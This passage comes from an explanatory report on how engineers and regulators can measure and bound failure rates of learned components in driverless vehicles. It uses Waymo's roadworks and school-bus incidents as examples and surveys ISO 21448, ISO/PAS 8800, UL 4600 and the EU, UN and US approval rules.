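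Such clusters reduce what engineers can learn from a count. With 13 independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in such a period would be 6.9 to 22. If the vehicles that failed on the same day all failed for the same reason, there were only three independent events, and the interval is 0.6 to 8.8. The upper limit is then 14 times the lower one instead of three times.

There are also too few incidents to tell whether the June update helped. The 11 autumn incidents and the 13 spring ones occurred in periods of similar length. Even if the vehicles had driven equally far on motorways in both periods and all the incidents were independent, the true rate could have fallen by about 60% or almost doubled. But Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles between the two recalls, and the company had restricted motorway driving for part of the spring. A single later incident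 is enough to show that the update did not remove the problem, but to show that the update halved it, Waymo would need to know how many closed lanes its vehicles passed correctly.

### A separate rate for each condition

Berk and colleagues use separate failure rates for different weather conditions. Engineers can do the same for other conditions to keep distribution shift out of their figures. In the roadworks example, the two rates of one per million and one per thousand hours stay valid whatever the share of roadworks. If the company plans to enter a city with more construction, it can calculate the new overall rate before sending any vehicles there.

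Some failures are better measured per encounter than per hour. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the software version in each incident, in enough detail to distinguish individual updates. With this information, one could calculate the share of stopped buses that each version passed illegally, which would not change merely because the fleet grew or the summer holidays began.

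Measuring failure rates separately for each driving condition requires more data. To show that a vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 hours of roadworks, engineers need about 3,000 hours there without a failure. If roadworks make up 0.1% of ordinary driving, that takes 3 million hours of ordinary driving, though engineers can shorten this by sending test vehicles to construction sites. The number of conditions also grows quickly, since five kinds of weather, four kinds of road, and day and night already give 40 combinations. A fleet may hardly ever meet some of them.

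A condition can also be too broad to have a stable failure rate. The Phoenix vehicles drove past ramp closure signs, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones. A single rate for "roadworks" would change with the mix of ramp and lane closures.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

If every release started from zero, a company that updated its software each month could never collect more than a month of evidence. Engineers therefore want to keep some credit for the driving done with earlier versions. Suppose they have confidence c that the old version meets its limit and confidence φ that the new one is no worse. The new version can miss the limit only if one of these beliefs is false, so their confidence that it meets the limit is at least

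c + φ − 1

If confidence is 95% for the old version and 90% for the comparison, the guaranteed confidence for the new version is 85%. After five releases in a row, with 90% confidence in each comparison and no new evidence about the limit, it falls to 45%. This is a worst case, but it shows that data from old driving loses its value after a few updates unless confidence in each comparison is very high.

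Engineers can support φ by running both versions on the same recordings. People then only need to examine the frames on which the outputs differ, because errors that both versions share don't affect which is worse. If the versions agree on 99.9% of frames, this saves nearly all the labelling. The test works best for perception, since recordings are less useful for judging planners. An update that seems limited to one component doesn't by itself justify assuming a high φ, as Waymo's prediction change shows.

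New driving can add confidence step by step. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have worked out mathematically when it is sound to start on a small scale and expand as long as no accident occurs. Their approach belongs to the conservative Bayesian methods described earlier. Suppose engineers are confident to a degree θ that a release has no dangerous flaw at all, and know nothing about its failure rate λ if it has one. After T failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next t hours is at most the largest value, over all λ, of

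(1 − θ)·e^(−λT)·(1 − e^(−λt)) / ( θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−λT) )

A flaw that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself already, and one that causes very rare failures will probably not do so in the next stage either. The worst case lies in between. For a θ of 90%:

| Failure-free driving so far | Greatest probability of a failure in the next stage |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| As long as the next stage | 2.6% |
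| Nine times as long | 0.4% |

These limits are useful for a company that adds vehicles in a city it already serves, but they do not apply to a new kind of road, because the formula assumes the same λ in both stages. A million hours on city streets would have provided little evidence about closed motorway lanes.

### Alarm limits

A company can also watch the rate continuously and react when it rises. The difficulty is that an engineer who checks the figures every day will sooner or later see an alarming run of failures by chance. A sequential test allows for this. The engineer compares two hypotheses, a tolerable rate λ₀ and an unacceptable rate λ₁, and after n failures in t hours calculates how much better the second explains the record:

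R = (λ₁/λ₀)ⁿ · e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t)

Each failure raises R, and each hour without a failure lowers it. If the true rate is λ₀ and failures are independent, the probability that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. If one failure in 100,000 hours is tolerable and five are not, the alarm limits are as follows:

| Failures since the release | Alarm if they occurred within |
|---|---|
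| 1 | No alarm |
| 2 | 5,600 hours |
| 3 | 46,000 hours |
| 4 | 86,000 hours |
| 5 | 126,000 hours |

If the failure rate has risen fivefold, the alarm typically comes after about four failures. A fleet that drives 130,000 hours a week would reach that number within days. For a failure that the budget tolerates only once in ten million hours, four failures at five times that rate would take about eight million hours, or more than a year for the same fleet. Companies can therefore monitor frequent events such as citations, hard braking or requests for help in this way, but for fatal crashes the alarm would come far too late.

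The independence assumption fails when several vehicles meet the same roadworks. If three vehicles failed in one closed lane in one night, the alarm would go off, and it should, because the whole fleet has the flaw. But the engineer should not conclude that the long-run failure rate has tripled. The engineer also has to restart the test from time to time, because a long period without failures pushes R so low that a sudden rise in the rate takes longer to detect.

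### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many vehicles share a new flaw. Suppose an update makes each vehicle fail once in 10,000 hours on average. If the whole fleet receives it at once, it causes an average of 13 failures in the first week. If 5% of the vehicles receive it, they drive 6,500 hours a week and have their first failure after about 11 days on average. The probability of at least one failure within four weeks is 93%, and after a failure the engineers can withdraw the update before most of the fleet has it.

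A staged release can miss rarer flaws. The school-bus flaw led to about 1.7 citations a week across the fleet, so a first stage with 5% of the vehicles would have produced about one citation in 12 weeks. Waymo took almost four weeks to expand the August release from its first vehicles to most of the fleet, and knows of no event caused by the flaw in that time. To catch the flaw, the first stage would have had to include many encounters with stopped school buses. A random 5% of the fleet mostly repeats easy driving, which is an argument for choosing the first vehicles by the conditions they meet.

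Releasing a repair in stages leaves the flaw in some vehicles for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus correction, and the last of the 12 citations came during that time. Engineers have to weigh the harm from the known flaw against the chance that a hurried correction introduces a new one.

### Keeping vehicles away from the problem

Restricting exposure is the fastest remedy, because nobody has to find the cause first. In the roadworks example, avoiding all roadworks would cut a vehicle's failures from 11 per million hours to one. NHTSA (2026) records that all affected Waymo vehicles had the interim weather limits and map changes by 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio flood. By comparison, the software correction for school buses took 44 days from the first known event to the first updated vehicle.

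A restriction can only keep vehicles out of conditions the company knows about in advance. If it knows of nine roadworks in ten beforehand, the vehicles still spend 0.1% of their time in roadworks and the failure rate is two per million hours. The unannounced roadworks may also be the hardest to recognise. Waymo's weather limits had this weakness in Atlanta, where the water rose before the official warning.

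Avoiding one hazard can increase exposure to others. Suppose a trip takes 15 minutes by motorway and 40 minutes through the city. Even if the failure rate per hour is the same on both routes, the longer trip has 2.7 times as many failures on average, and city streets have more pedestrians. Waymo's current ban on all motorways is therefore not obviously safer than a ban on only the motorways where crews are working, if the company can find out in time which ones they are.

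A vehicle that avoids motorways also collects no evidence that it could return to them. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue motorway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can prevent a vehicle from entering a closed lane, but each time they take over, engineers have to judge whether the vehicle would have corrected itself. The failure rate then depends partly on that judgement.

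## What do standards and regulators accept when no stable failure rate exists?

Most regulators accept a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, together with reports on how it performs once on the road. Regulators rarely require a manufacturer to prove a failure rate for a learned component.

### ISO 21448: acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network failing to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make the known hazardous ones safe by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives, and they search for unknown hazardous ones until few are likely to remain.

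How few is enough depends on the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the developer argues is tolerable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that can justify one:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires the new system to be as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.
- ALARP requires developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
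- MEM (minimal endogenous mortality) allows a technology to add only a little to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

The choice of principle changes the budget. Railway engineers commonly interpret MEM as a limit of one death a year per 100,000 people exposed. If each of those people spends 300 hours a year in robotaxis, the limit becomes one death per 30 million hours, three times stricter than the EU's example figure. ALARP has no fixed limit, because it depends on what further improvements would cost.

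Developers then turn the criterion into validation targets, the results that tests must achieve. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a paper by BMW engineers, gives the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because an attentive driver can correct it. By the zero-failure rule, the validation target could be 3,000 hours without a failure, which a few test cars can drive in months. Without a driver to correct mistakes, the limit is far stricter and the developer has to divide it among components. According to the paper, ISO 21448 recommends this division but is "vague on how to accomplish that".

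ISO 21448 can apply to functions that ISO 26262 leaves without an integrity level. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, they assign the function no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. But if the system's network wrongly judges a road suitable and the driver lets go, someone could be severely injured, so the developer still has to assess the remaining risk.

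### ISO/PAS 8800: evidence about AI components

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the two older standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by an AI component's insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). Much of the evidence concerns data, such as whether the training images cover the conditions the vehicle will drive in.

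The document doesn't set an error rate. BMW's engineers point out that, before using it, the developer should already have derived a performance requirement for the AI component from the vehicle's criterion under the older standards. They find no usable method for this in ISO 21448, so a developer can follow both documents and still not know how many pedestrians the detector is allowed to miss. Oboril and colleagues' motorway calculation is an attempt to provide such a method.

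### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its authors start from one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. For a robotaxi, one branch might run as follows:

1. The vehicle is acceptably safe on mapped city streets in daylight.
2. It hits pedestrians no more often than its budget allows.
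3. Its detector rarely takes longer than a second to find a pedestrian near its path.
4. Test results support this, and the test streets resemble the streets in service.

An assessor can challenge any step, for example by asking whether the test streets had as many schoolchildren as the real ones.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised dashboards of crash totals, led the drafting. The standard lists topics the developer must address or justify omitting, but it does not prescribe a failure rate or test mileage.

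To keep the case valid after release, developers attach safety performance indicators to its claims. An indicator combines a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful even if nobody has been hurt. An indicator for the detector above might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the indicator | Content |
|---|---|
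| Claim | In daylight, the detector takes longer than a second to find a pedestrian near the vehicle's path in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| Measurement | Late detections, found by tracing each detected pedestrian back through earlier frames |
| Threshold | 17 late detections in 10,000 encounters |
| Response | Lower the speed limit near pedestrians and look for the cause |

A detector that only just meets the claim averages ten late detections per 10,000 encounters. If late detections are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of reaching 17 or more. If its rate doubles, that chance rises to 78%. A large fleet could collect 10,000 encounters within days, so engineers would soon see the effect of a new release or a change of season.

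The indicator therefore remains useful when the failure rate isn't stable. But it doesn't cover pedestrians the vehicle never detected, because nobody can trace them back. The developer needs another indicator for those, such as objects that only the second channel reported.

### European type approval

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours is only an example of a safety criterion, and manufacturers may set their own. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that a manufacturer's criterion may be qualitative or may rely on expert judgement where accident data are too coarse.

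*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi manufacturer therefore has to compare its vehicles with something like taxis, which is hard to do without estimating how often each causes harm.

The regulation also uses "failure" more narrowly than engineers do in a failure budget. Under the regulation, a component fails when a fault stops it from behaving as intended. A missed detection belongs to a separate category, functional insufficiencies. A budget that counted only failures in the legal sense would leave out most of what goes wrong in a neural network.

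The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management, its results in set traffic scenarios, and its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. To estimate the remaining risk, Ciuffo and colleagues suggest simulating many scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs. Engineers can also replay entire recorded trips with one version of the software and estimate how often that version would have crashed. Replay suits frequent updates, since a new release can be run through years of recordings before any vehicle receives it. But recordings test perception better than planning. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such results with qualitative arguments.

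After approval, the manufacturer must also notify the authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries needing medical assistance. It has one month to report problems it needs to remedy, and Ciuffo and colleagues expect it to find the root cause in that time. Every year it must show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before launch, so a manufacturer that claimed a failure rate at approval would have to defend it again each year.

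The EU also limits how many vehicles can share an undiscovered flaw. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces a draft text that describes a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which cars park without a driver. Suppose a company registers 1,500 robotaxis of one type at the start of each year and each drives 3,000 hours a year. The fleet would need a little over three years without a death to reach the 30 million hours needed to demonstrate the EU's example figure at 95% confidence.

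### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each member of that agreement has to put the rules into effect through its own regulatory process, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

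Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object.

The central principle of UNECE's January draft regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). This standard is higher than that of the average driver but harder to test, because accident statistics don't separate competent and careful drivers from the rest.

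The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and monitor its vehicles in service. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a requirement to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The manufacturer proposes the target for ODD coverage, which is how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests cover.

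High coverage doesn't prove a low failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer divides the ODD into 500 kinds of situation and the vehicle passes ten tests in each. Coverage is then 100%, but ten passes only show with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails less than 26% of the time in that kind of situation. The 5,000 passes together lower the limit to 0.06%, but only if all 500 kinds are equally common on the road.

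### Recalls and permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software before release. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use. The court defined "significant" only as more than a trivial number and set no rate.

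NHTSA can act on a handful of similar incidents without knowing how many hours the fleet has driven, which suits components without a stable failure rate. For example, Waymo recalled its software over how its vehicles behaved around school buses, although it knew of no collisions. The drawback is that the evidence usually consists of failures on public roads.

California also requires permits. Companies that test vehicles there have long had to report disengagements, when a driver takes over or the system switches itself off. These counts are a poor measure of the failure rate because cautious test drivers take over more often. The state's current rules also cover driving-system failures and immobilised vehicles. Immobilisations are more informative for a failure budget than disengagements because they show how a failure ended and, if the company records the times, how long the vehicle blocked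 the road. The Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a permit without showing that a rate has crossed a threshold, as it did when it banned Waymo from motorways after incidents that injured nobody.

### Aircraft and trains

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for machine learning in November 2025. They build on learning assurance, the agency's term for evidence that the data are complete and representative, that training followed a controlled process, and that the model performs as required on data it has not seen. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and excludes models that keep learning in flight. Aviation already has numerical limits for whole systems, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but the applicant still has to connect the model's measured errors to those limits, as Pai did for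 the taxiing aircraft. Thomas and Conrad note that ED-324, an industry standard meant to help, missed its planned date of the end of 2024.

Railway standards give even less guidance. Software engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code. Thomas and Conrad explain that this evidence doesn't work for a neural network, because one randomly chosen image can run nearly all of the network's code and reveal almost nothing about what it has learned.

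safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless trains, set a number anyway. Its perception system may fail in 1% of the cases in which it has to act. By the zero-failure rule, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would demonstrate this, and the figure doesn't change merely because obstacles become more common. The project's safety argument also relies on development processes adapted to perception, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

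Whether 1% is strict enough depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed two difficult encounters a day for their freight train. At that rate, a system that failed in 1% of encounters would miss an obstacle every 1,200 hours, over 8,000 times as often as their target allows. If obstacles appeared once in 100,000 hours, the same system would meet the target exactly.

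Human train drivers are a poor benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite a simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours, but also a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Perfect perception might not prevent many of the other 70% either, because a train needs a long distance to stop, so the study may make 1% look stricter than it is.

### After a software update

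Retraining can invalidate evidence that took years to collect, and the instruments differ in who has to approve the new version.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Repeat the affected analyses and tests, and include problems seen on the road |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Check the new training data and test the retrained model |
| UL 4600 | Find the claims that the change affects and renew their evidence |
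| EU and UN type approval | Apply to extend the approval if the update affects approved characteristics |
| US federal law | Nothing in advance, but file a recall if the update repairs a safety defect |
| California | Seek approval for significant changes, such as new driving conditions |
| EASA proposals | Verify the retrained model before it goes into service |

Under type approval, much depends on what "affects" means. Waymo's school-bus failures began with a change to prediction, and a company that considered only that component might well have judged that the approved behaviour was unchanged. Requiring approval for every update would prevent this mistake but delay repairs. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a Dutch submission to the UN forum proposing an approach to AI that would avoid "re-approval of model updates".

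### Would a required number be false precision?

Some researchers argue that a numerical target gives a false impression of precision when nobody can measure the rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* takes this position on software in general, and Butler and Finelli's calculations support it for very low rates. BMW's example of three voting sensors illustrates the problem. Its result of 1.1 failures in 100,000 assumes that the sensors fail independently. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the figure three to six times higher, and the 1,000 test encounters are far too few to rule out such a correlation.

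BMW's engineers answer this objection well by including the uncertainty in the number. In their calculation, a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians counts as missing one in 1,002, so having less data raises the estimated miss rate. They also vary the assumptions to find out which ones affect the result most. They argue that developers of perception systems cannot avoid using numbers. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, but if a detector must locate every pedestrian up to 50 metres away to the nearest metre, enough testing will always produce a violation. A developer who releases the detector anyway has accepted some error rate, even if it is unstated. Kläs and colleagues make much the same argument about faults that remain after development.

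Process evidence alone is weak for the same reason. An audit can establish that a company searched carefully for hazards, but a careful company might still have a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100. Koopman proposes using indicators, which supply numbers for individual claims without requiring anyone to know the fatality rate before launch. This seems the most practical of the proposals, but the developer still needs a failure budget to set the thresholds. A limit of one late detection in 1,000 encounters makes sense only if someone has worked out how many late detections the vehicle can tolerate.

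Mobileye argues that a good crash record is necessary but not sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a mean time between failures (MTBF) at least as good as that of human drivers. It also requires the company to eliminate unreasonable risks and disclose the boundary it sets between reasonable and unreasonable ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that matching the human average is not enough, because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers and society also expects each driver to take care. Waymo's school-bus failures support this argument, because they would not have changed an MTBF based on collisions.

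A weakness of the additional requirement is that the company that sells the vehicle also decides which risks are reasonable. Disclosure lets others object, but it doesn't settle who is right. MTBF is also not always as easy to measure as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say. It is easy to measure for minor collisions, but even Waymo's fleet has not yet driven far enough to measure it for deaths. If a good MTBF for fatal crashes is a necessary condition, no manufacturer can show before launch that its vehicles meet it, so regulators have to decide how many vehicles may drive while the evidence accumulates.
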